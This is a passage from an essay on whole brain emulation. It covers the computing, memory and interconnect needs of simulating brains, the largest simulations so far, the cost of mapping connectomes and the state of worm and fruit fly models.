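Ten V100 chips could supply the 10^15 FLOP/s in Carlsmith's central estimate, but they could not hold the model in memory. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes one byte, the synaptic weights fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so ten hold at most 320 gigabytes. Storing the weights would take at least 3,000 chips, which together could supply about 300 times the computing power in Carlsmith's estimate.

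Besides storing the weights, the machine has to bring each one from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The rate at which it can do this is its memory bandwidth. When a model is too big for one chip, spikes have to travel between chips over a network called the interconnect, which limits how much data can pass and how soon each message arrives. A computer with low memory bandwidth or a poor interconnect will run a brain model slowly, however many FLOP/s it can perform.

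### Two reference models

In the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what two kinds of brain model would need from a computer. The simpler kind uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron is a single point in the model, and its voltage rises with incoming current and leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Simulating one neuron this way takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. When a spike reaches a synapse, it produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

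The more detailed kind of model divides every neuron into five compartments and solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in each. It also gives each synapse a pool of resources that spikes use up and that refills over time, so a rapid burst of spikes can temporarily weaken or strengthen the connection.

Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so both would produce an emulation that can react but can't form new memories. Both also leave out glia and the chemicals that modulate whole populations of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call the five-compartment model only moderately complex, because a faithful emulation might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. They count the computation needed to run a finished model but not to fit it to data, which they found too variable to estimate.

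Under these assumptions, one modern graphics processor (GPU) can simulate the brain of the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, or of a fruit fly, with about 140,000. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating it would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which a small cluster of GPUs could supply. For a human brain, they estimate 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and about 10^19 FLOP/s, which would require one of the largest clusters in existence.

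These figures are rough, even for this field. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates that simulating a neuron and its synapses takes 1 to 10 million operations per second. For the human brain's 86 billion neurons, the total is about 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, at least ten times lower than the figure in the report that Schons led.

### Processors have outgrown memory

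In 2004, the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator performed 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American machine that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes. It is about 42,400 times as fast but has 540 times as much memory, so the memory available for each FLOP/s is down from about 0.24 bytes to about 0.003 bytes.

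Data transfer speeds have lagged too. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

The gap is a particular problem for brain models. A chip that trains a language model multiplies large blocks of numbers, and can use each number many times after fetching it. In a brain simulation, when a spike reaches synapses, the chip has to fetch weights scattered across memory and does only a few operations with each. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that memory bandwidth and interconnect delays were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation it examined.

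### One emulation, counted in chips

A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how many chips the five-compartment human model would need. All its figures are rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendix with the detailed calculations.

The memo assumes 170 trillion synapses, each of which the computer updates every 0.1 milliseconds at a cost of about 8 FLOP:

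(1.7 × 10^14) × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The neurons themselves add only about 3 × 10^17, or 2%. An H100, a GPU that AI companies use widely, performs 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s with its general-purpose circuits:

(1.4 × 10^19) ÷ (67 × 10^12) ≈ 200,000 chips

The H100 is much faster when it uses its tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but these are poorly suited to a brain's sparse, irregular connections. The State of Brain Emulation Report, by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s, could run a human emulation. It credits the cluster with a theoretical 10^20 FLOP/s, but that figure depends on tensor cores, which weakens the comparison. With general-purpose circuits, the cluster would manage 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of what the model needs, although switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers would roughly close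 the gap.

The machine would also need enough bandwidth to read every synapse ten thousand times per second. That is about 27 × 10^18 bytes per second, which raises the memo's count to between 400,000 and a million chips.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire perhaps one to five times per second, so in more than 99.9% of the updates no spike has arrived. Carlsmith's count assumes that a computer can skip idle synapses, and an event-driven simulation does this. When a spike arrives, the program calculates in one step how far the synapse's state has decayed since the previous spike. The memo allows about 100 FLOP per arrival. At one spike per second, simulating the synapses takes 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 800 times less than before.

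The whole model does not become 800 times cheaper, though. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe currents that change continuously, so the computer still has to solve them at every step. The neurons' share, which was 2% of the original total, is now nearly all of it:

(1.7 × 10^16) + (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This is about a 44-fold reduction. Scattered memory access and traffic between chips offset some of it, so the memo gives a realistic range of 10 to 50. It also doubles the computation to allow for long-term plasticity and halves it for 16-bit numbers, which leaves 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Between 4,500 and 15,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

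But idle synapses still take up memory. The memo estimates that the model's state, including the extra variables for plasticity, fills 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the state takes about 38,000 to 63,000 chips. The memo gives a lower range of 10,000 to 40,000. The top figure assumes that 16-bit numbers shrink the state to about 3.5 petabytes. The lower figures assume that builders can also delete the weakest synapses, perhaps 50% to 90% of them, until only 1 or 2 petabytes remain. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning. Without pruning, one emulation needs roughly 40,000 to 60,000 chips, which would cost $80,000 to $120,000 an hour at the memo's price of $2 per chip per hour.

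The interconnect also limits how fast an emulation could run. All the chips have to finish one step and exchange spikes before any of them can start the next. In the memo's central case of 20,000 chips, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to compute a step. At five times real time, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times real time, it can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the computation alone. More chips would shorten the computation but not the time messages spend in transit. At a hundred times real time, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single round trip on the network.

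Some engineers build event-driven computation into the hardware. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model of the full fruit fly connectome that runs on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The largest neuromorphic system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as the human brain, but matching the memo's figure of 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300. Event-driven methods also save less in dense networks that fire rapidly, because much of the computation then goes to keeping track of the events.

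### The largest simulations so far

The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to simulate a mammalian brain, put biological detail ahead of size. It began in 2005 with the aim of building a digital rodent brain, and in 2013 the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals with about €1 billion to spend over a decade. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data but says several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain's partial models of the rat brain reached 4.2 million neurons, around 2% of the total. Their builders had to make assumptions about the wiring, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre. Nobody has yet used a brain model to control a simulated rodent body.

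Other groups have built much larger models, mostly by using simpler neurons.

| Model and machine | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 times slower than real time |
| Human brain, 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
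| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Human brain, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues tested their model of it on a reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes per second. This is within the range of 20 to 100 recorded in various animals, but that range is so wide that many different models would also match it.

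Lu and colleagues, who ran the human-scale model on 14,012 GPUs, compared it with functional MRI scans of people looking at pictures. These scans track changes in blood oxygen, which follow the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons after a delay. The team adjusted the model's parameters until its simulated scans resembled the real ones. The correlation between the two was then above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures with a correlation of 0.655. These results are weak evidence that the model works as a brain does, because the researchers had fitted it to the same kind of data, and many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same averages.

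The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku was mainly a computing achievement. It ran on 145,728 of the supercomputer's nodes, which are separate computers linked together, and it kept getting faster as the team added more. But it used only about 2% of the 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for Fugaku.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest human-scale run, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run used 18,432 nodes with a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and sustained about 1% of that peak, partly because spikes produce very small messages. The average message was 357 bytes, whereas a network link approaches full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, which is consistent with the estimates above.

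Feng and colleagues also found a way to save memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. Their synapses are random draws from statistical distributions and never change, so the computer can discard them and generate the same ones from a stored seed whenever a neuron fires. In a test on under 1% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regenerating synapses would not work for a copy of a real brain, because no seed would reproduce a particular person's wiring or a synapse that had changed through learning.

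To check the model's behaviour, the researchers plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, once under normal conditions and once under conditions meant to represent epilepsy. The normal network fired steadily, while the epileptic one fired in irregular clusters. This is a reasonable first check for a model meant for studying brain disorders, but it doesn't test whether the network can perceive, remember or decide anything.

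### Human scale without human behaviour

Two of these models have as many neurons as a human brain, but neither can hold a conversation, learn a trade or control a body. So a network doesn't become intelligent just because it has enough neurons and synapses. Bostrom's argument also required learning rules, an initial architecture and sensory input, and these simulations had very little of any of these.

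In particular, they tested neither of the two ways a brain model might become intelligent. One is to copy a brain that has already learned, but both teams inferred their models' wiring from scans that cannot show individual connections. Lu and colleagues used scans divided into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average, and estimated how likely the cubes were to be connected. The other is to let the model learn for itself. Feng and colleagues prevented this by keeping the synapses fixed, because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set the parameters of plasticity across a whole brain. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to scans instead of having it learn from experience. Speed would have been an obstacle anyway, since a model that runs 100 times slower than real time needs a century to simulate one year of childhood.

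Supporters of emulation therefore reply that the large simulations lacked accurate wiring and parameters, so their failure to behave like brains is weak evidence about what a better model would do. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report, identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. Smaller models give this view some support. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the mouse visual cortex, inferred the connections from laboratory measurements, and tuned them until the model's firing matched recordings from living mice. No human-scale model has passed such a close test of individual cells.

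Missing data is a plausible explanation for the failures of brain models, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure, because every model so far has lacked some data. A fairer test is to model an animal whose wiring is already known, which today means a worm or a fruit fly. If missing data is holding the models back, the computing estimates also matter less, because faster computers will not do much to bring emulation closer.

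The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, took a similar position in May 2026. It expected a human emulation to need roughly an entire data centre, and said that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. The institute's view isn't independent of the State of Brain Emulation Report, which one of its researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote. But Arkhipov works on models of the mouse brain, where researchers already face the same problem with far fewer neurons.

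## Mapping a brain and measuring how its cells behave

Copying a brain requires both a map of its wiring and measurements of how the wired parts behave. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that neither is useful without the other. Researchers get the map from dead tissue and most of the measurements from living tissue. In large brains, mapping has much more room to improve than measurement, because dead tissue can be preserved for as long as it takes to image it.

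### From tissue to wiring diagram

To map an animal's brain, technicians pump chemicals through it as the animal dies, to fix every structure in place. They then remove the brain, stain it so that the cell membranes stand out, and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. A microscope photographs each slice. Software aligns the pictures and stacks them into a single image made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

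The voxels have to be tiny to capture the finest wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues put the width of a synapse at 200 to 800 nanometres, but the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across, and the gap between the two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30. Researchers therefore usually want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 20 nanometres, the tracing software has to follow a one-millimetre axon through 50,000 images. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces, so the map loses every connection beyond the break, or merges two neurons into one, which adds connections that don't exist. Human proofreaders find and correct these errors by hand.

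The last step is to assign properties to every cell and synapse, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly it acts, and how much input a cell needs before it fires. The microscope partly determines how much researchers can learn about these properties from dead tissue.

### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, which can easily resolve the thinnest axons. The grey images show membranes and other dense structures. They reveal where a synapse is, but very little about which chemical it releases, which receptors the receiving cell has, or which ion channels the cells contain.

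A light microscope can pick out particular molecules by colour, but it blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

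In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used this method to trace the neurons in a small block of mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. In the same block they labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that marks direct electrical contacts, which electron microscopes usually miss.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
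| Finest detail | Under 10 nm within a slice | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth |
| Speed of one machine | 100 to 200 million voxels per second, with 91 beams | 17 million voxels per second |
| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million per instrument | A standard laboratory light microscope |
| Molecules | Very few | More than 20 proteins in one sample |

Tavakoli and colleagues used larger voxels, so the difference in speed is smaller when measured by volume, with the electron microscope about five times faster. At these rates, one electron microscope would need about 80 years to image a mouse brain, and one light microscope about 370. But light microscopes are cheap enough to buy in large numbers, and some are faster. One design has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but far too coarsely to trace every neuron, and nobody has yet combined that speed with the necessary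 detail.

The molecular labels probably matter more for emulation than the speed does, because a model needs the properties of the cells as well as their connections. But Tavakoli and colleagues' block was only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so expansion microscopy is still unproven at the scale that electron microscopy has reached.

Storage is a smaller problem than the size of the raw images suggests. At 10-nanometre resolution, images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. But software can already compress such images up to 128-fold and leave them clear enough for tracing neurons, and researchers don't need to keep them all permanently. The finished wiring diagram, at about 100 bits per synapse, would take up about 2 petabytes, about a millionth as much as the raw images.

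### What a map costs

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, covering the 300 or so neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They traced it by hand, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron.

Mouse neurons are larger and branch more. Correcting just the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. He also cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, which estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so proofreading would cost $100 to $300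 per neuron. At Schons's price, proofreading would cost $70 billion in total, which is probably too high because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace.

Software may already have made these estimates obsolete. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, which generates many ways to join the fragments of a neuron and uses a neural network to identify which results look like real cells. On high-quality images, it increased the rate of proofreading 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If those are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7 million of them. At $10 an hour, the wage Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the work would cost about $75 million. Without the 84-fold gain, it would cost about $6 billion, close to the bottom of the Wellcome range.

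A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so proofreading it at PATHFINDER's rate would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. Schons assumes that proofreading will soon be almost entirely automatic, so he expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars. He multiplies by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map. Elsewhere in the essay, he guesses that an entire human emulation would cost tens of billions, which makes sense only if mapping becomes much cheaper by then.

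Even if proofreading were free, imaging would still cost money. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or roughly 700,000 machine-hours. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running one at $1,000 to $5,000 per hour, so the imaging would cost $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion, several times the Wellcome estimate. A single microscope would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain.

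The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier instead of automating the corrections. It uses viruses to give neurons the genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination, which works as a barcode. Software can then recognise that two fragments belong to the same cell even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. In part of a mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these barcodes as with a single-colour label. Getting the viruses into every neuron is difficult because the best ones that travel through the blood reach only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. The neurons also have to make the proteins while they are alive, so copying a person's brain this way would require infecting the person with the viruses beforehand.

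### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue comes from MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team showed films to one awake mouse and recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex over 14 sessions. They then sliced the same cubic millimetre of tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes, which produced more than a petabyte of data. The block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up about 0.2% of the mouse's brain.

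By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons of more than 1,700 neurons, under 2% of the total. If every neuron took 40 hours, finishing the block would take 4.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,400 people. Proofreading is even less complete for a similar block of human cortex, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. When Shapson-Coe and colleagues released it in 2024, proofreaders had checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

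Still, the corrected axons were enough to reveal a pattern. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* compares the wiring with the recordings, and its main finding is that neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to form synapses with each other than their positions alone would predict. This holds both within and between visual areas. The researchers worked out what each neuron responds to partly with a neural network trained on its activity, so the finding depends to some extent on how good that network is.

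A rule like this gives only the odds that two neurons connect, so it is useful for building a generic brain model but much less useful for copying an individual brain.

### What the wiring leaves open

Two brains with identical wiring diagrams could behave quite differently, because even a perfect map of the connections doesn't show everything that determines when a neuron fires. If neuron A forms five synapses on neuron B, whether a spike in A makes B fire depends on how strong those synapses are, how close B already is to its threshold, which ion channels B has, and which chemicals are diffusing through the tissue at the time. A mouse brain contains between 500 and 850 different peptides, many of them signalling molecules, and researchers can track only a handful in a living animal.

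Some of the missing information is about how cells react within milliseconds. Modellers need to know how a neuron's voltage responds to incoming current, how the effect of each spike rises and fades, and how a rapid burst of spikes temporarily weakens or strengthens a synapse. Neuroscientists can measure all of this precisely by sealing a fine glass electrode onto each of two connected cells, stimulating one and recording from the other. The method is far too slow for billions of cells, so modellers hope to measure some cells of each type and give typical values to the rest.

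Changes over hours and days are harder to measure. To find out how a synapse learns, researchers need to record its activity and know its state before and after. A scan of a dead brain shows only one state, however sharp the images are. The changes also involve long chains of chemical reactions that are difficult to follow in living tissue, and new branches can take days or weeks to grow. Zanichelli and colleagues think the field is largely unable to track these changes reliably. But many synapses may share a learning rule, even though each has its own strength. If so, researchers could work out the rule in other animals and apply it to the brain they had scanned.

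If researchers reproduced cells' fast reactions but not their slow changes, the emulation would be frozen, meaning it couldn't learn. A frozen copy of an adult might answer questions about its childhood and then have no memory of being asked, but it could still be useful. A frozen generic model would be useless as a route to AI because it would never acquire any knowledge.

### Reading function from structure

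No method now in sight could record the behaviour of every neuron in a large brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings sample about a million mouse neurons twice per second, which is too slow to detect single spikes. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain properly would take 200 samples per neuron per second, or 14 billion samples per second across the brain, about 7,000 times the current rate. In people, the best electrodes can follow about a hundred neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery.

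Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect models of mammalian brains to rely on inferring what cells do from what they look like. The best evidence that this can work comes from a 2021 study in which Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. A modeller with a good enough scan could therefore estimate synaptic strengths without recording from the cells.

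This result is important because synaptic strengths are by far the most numerous quantities in a brain model. But it comes from one region of the mouse brain, and a modeller can't tell from size when a neuron will fire, how a synapse responds to rapid bursts, or how it will change with experience. Maps with molecular labels might reveal some of those properties. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to predict function from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the method to larger brains. Schons considers the approach promising but speculative. It could fail if structure relates to function differently in mouse or human neurons than in those of a worm or fish.

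### Fitting a model to recorded activity

Researchers can also train an artificial neural network to predict what real neurons do, without modeling the biology. Eric Wang and colleagues in the MICrONS consortium did this in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). A foundation model is a large network that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The team trained theirs on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching natural films.

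The network has four parts. The first estimates what reached the mouse's retina from the film and the position of the mouse's pupil. The second tracks the mouse's behaviour, such as how fast it was running. The third, a shared core, does most of the visual processing, and the fourth converts the core's output into a prediction for each neuron. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core as it was and retrained the other parts. The resulting model predicted the new mouse's neural responses better than a network trained on that mouse alone. It also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data.

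More surprisingly, the model could predict anatomy. Stanford University (2025) reports that a version for the MICrONS mouse predicted the types and locations of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The researchers checked these predictions against the electron microscope images.

The model is still a simulation, not an emulation. The same core worked for eight mice whose brains were wired differently, so its internal connections can't match the synapses of any one of them. It covers only part of the visual cortex, and it can't learn as a mouse does. Models built on so few assumptions about biology also need enormous amounts of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis which found that even for the worm, a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

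Several groups are now trying to make such models much larger. Stanford University's *The Enigma Project* describes networks of about a billion parameters that learn from what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented a model of how the human brain responds to pictures, sound and language. The company trained it on more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI scans from about 720 people.

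The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which launched on 2 November 2026, is more ambitious. The Transmitter reports that the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of data over five years from roughly 100 people, about 140 hours each. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. The researchers plan to scan them with a powerful MRI machine, which can locate brain activity to within about a millimetre but can't time it well, and with a helmet that senses the brain's magnetic fields, which is accurate to the millisecond but poor at locating activity.

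Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes a "super-resolution hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model that has to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps as fine as electrodes inside the brain would give.

A serious problem with this idea is that a cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and a vast number of different spike patterns would look the same to both scanners. The team also plans to use the scanners one after the other, so no single moment of brain activity will appear in both sets of data. Extra constraints rule out some patterns, and the hypothesis can be tested against recordings from patients with epilepsy, who sometimes have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. But until the model predicts such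 recordings, there is little reason to believe it captures what individual neurons do.

There are other doubts about the project's feasibility and usefulness besides resolution. Chan reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) that nine days after the launch, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. Neuroscientists also disagree about what a successful model would teach them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

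An emulation needs to model the causes of brain activity correctly, and the best way to test this is to interfere with the brain. If researchers silence a group of neurons, a model with the right causes should predict what happens next. A model that has only learned which patterns usually occur together may fail to, because its training data never included the interference.

### Whether data is the bottleneck

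Small animals provide the strongest support for the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that brain emulation mainly lacks data. Schons points out that 1980s computers could have run a simple model of every neuron in the worm, yet there is still no great model of a worm, and the best recordings cover only about half its neurons for a few minutes. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises a Warwick review that supports a similar view of human brains. The review concludes that a copy's accuracy depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure and keep measuring, as well as on computing power.

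Different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce the same activity, so a model can match a recording perfectly and still be wrong. More data of the current kind won't be enough to rule out the wrong models. Researchers also need experiments that stimulate or silence chosen cells, and they need recordings and wiring maps from the same animal. Both kinds of data are much rarer than ordinary recordings.

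The data also have to be compatible. *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter by a former co-leader of work at the Blue Brain Project, gives the example of a small voltage that arises between the fluid in an electrode and the fluid around the cell. Some laboratories correct for it, others don't, and many don't report whether they did. The difference can shift a measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts, enough to make a model neuron fire far too easily or hardly at all. When Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues accounted for differences in method across thousands of published results, the share of new recordings they could assign to the right type of neuron rose from 48% to 81%. The opinion piece's writer founded a company that develops data standards, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but Tripathy's result supports it independently.

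Data and algorithms also can't be cleanly separated. The biggest recent fall in the projected cost of a mouse connectome came from an algorithm, PATHFINDER. And since nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain, a human emulation will need a reliable method for working out function from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves list this as an unsolved problem, along with the question of which biological details matter at all. So although a shortage of data describes well what is holding back emulation of a worm or a fly, researchers trying to emulate a human brain also lack the method that would turn the data into a working model.

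## Tests on the worm and the fruit fly

If copying a brain works at all, it should work first in worms and fruit flies, because we already have their wiring diagrams and enough computing power to simulate them. Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The fly has more than 400 times as many neurons, yet a very simple model of it has made good predictions about a few of its circuits.

### Why the worm remains unsolved

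*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives for roughly two weeks. It crawls, searches for food, sleeps, and learns to approach smells it has encountered with food. White and Brenner's 1986 map of its roughly 300 neurons, which combines pieces of several worms, shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical contacts. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals and found that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another.

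The map also omits much of what a modeller needs. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage probably rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes, so a model has to get each cell's electrical properties right, but researchers have measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels. Many signals also bypass the synapses. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes any of them.

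OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, tried to model the whole worm, from ion channels to muscles. Where contributors had no measurements of the worm's ion channels, they used values from related channels in other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the body, so it can't sense the results of its movements. It doesn't seek food or comfortable temperatures, and it doesn't learn.

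BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its virtual worm has 96 muscles, senses an attractive chemical and zigzags towards it. When the researchers removed the model's synapses and electrical contacts, the worm could no longer move forward properly. But the model has only 136 neurons, and the team checked five of them against electrode recordings. They adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and one realistic behaviour is weak evidence that the resulting settings are correct.

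It is hard to tell whether nobody has emulated the worm because the problem is difficult or because few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron in the worm to learn how each turns inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Until someone does this, the failure to emulate the worm is evidence against the claim that a wiring diagram is enough, but not against emulation in general.

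### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to build a working model of 127,400 neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024).

All of them are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with identical settings. Each rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. Between spikes, two equations describe it, where v is the voltage and g is the input the cell is currently receiving:

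dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) ÷ 20 ms

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5 ms

The voltage therefore drifts towards a level that the input sets, while the input itself fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron that has just fired can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the value of g in each cell it connects to changes by

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV.

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. The map doesn't show this directly, so the team inferred it from the chemical each neuron releases, which software predicted from the microscope images.

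The researchers tuned only one number, 0.275. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. With these settings, one spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Weaker connections matter only when several spikes arrive close together.

The model's neurons stay silent until some of them are activated. The researchers made chosen sensory neurons fire at random moments and recorded which other neurons fired during one simulated second. They repeated each simulation 30 times. They mostly studied feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its mouthpart, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 when the connection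 strengths were randomly shuffled. The response therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on having a large network.

The team then tested the model on living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron with light, one type at a time, and watched whether the mouthpart moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 caused movement.

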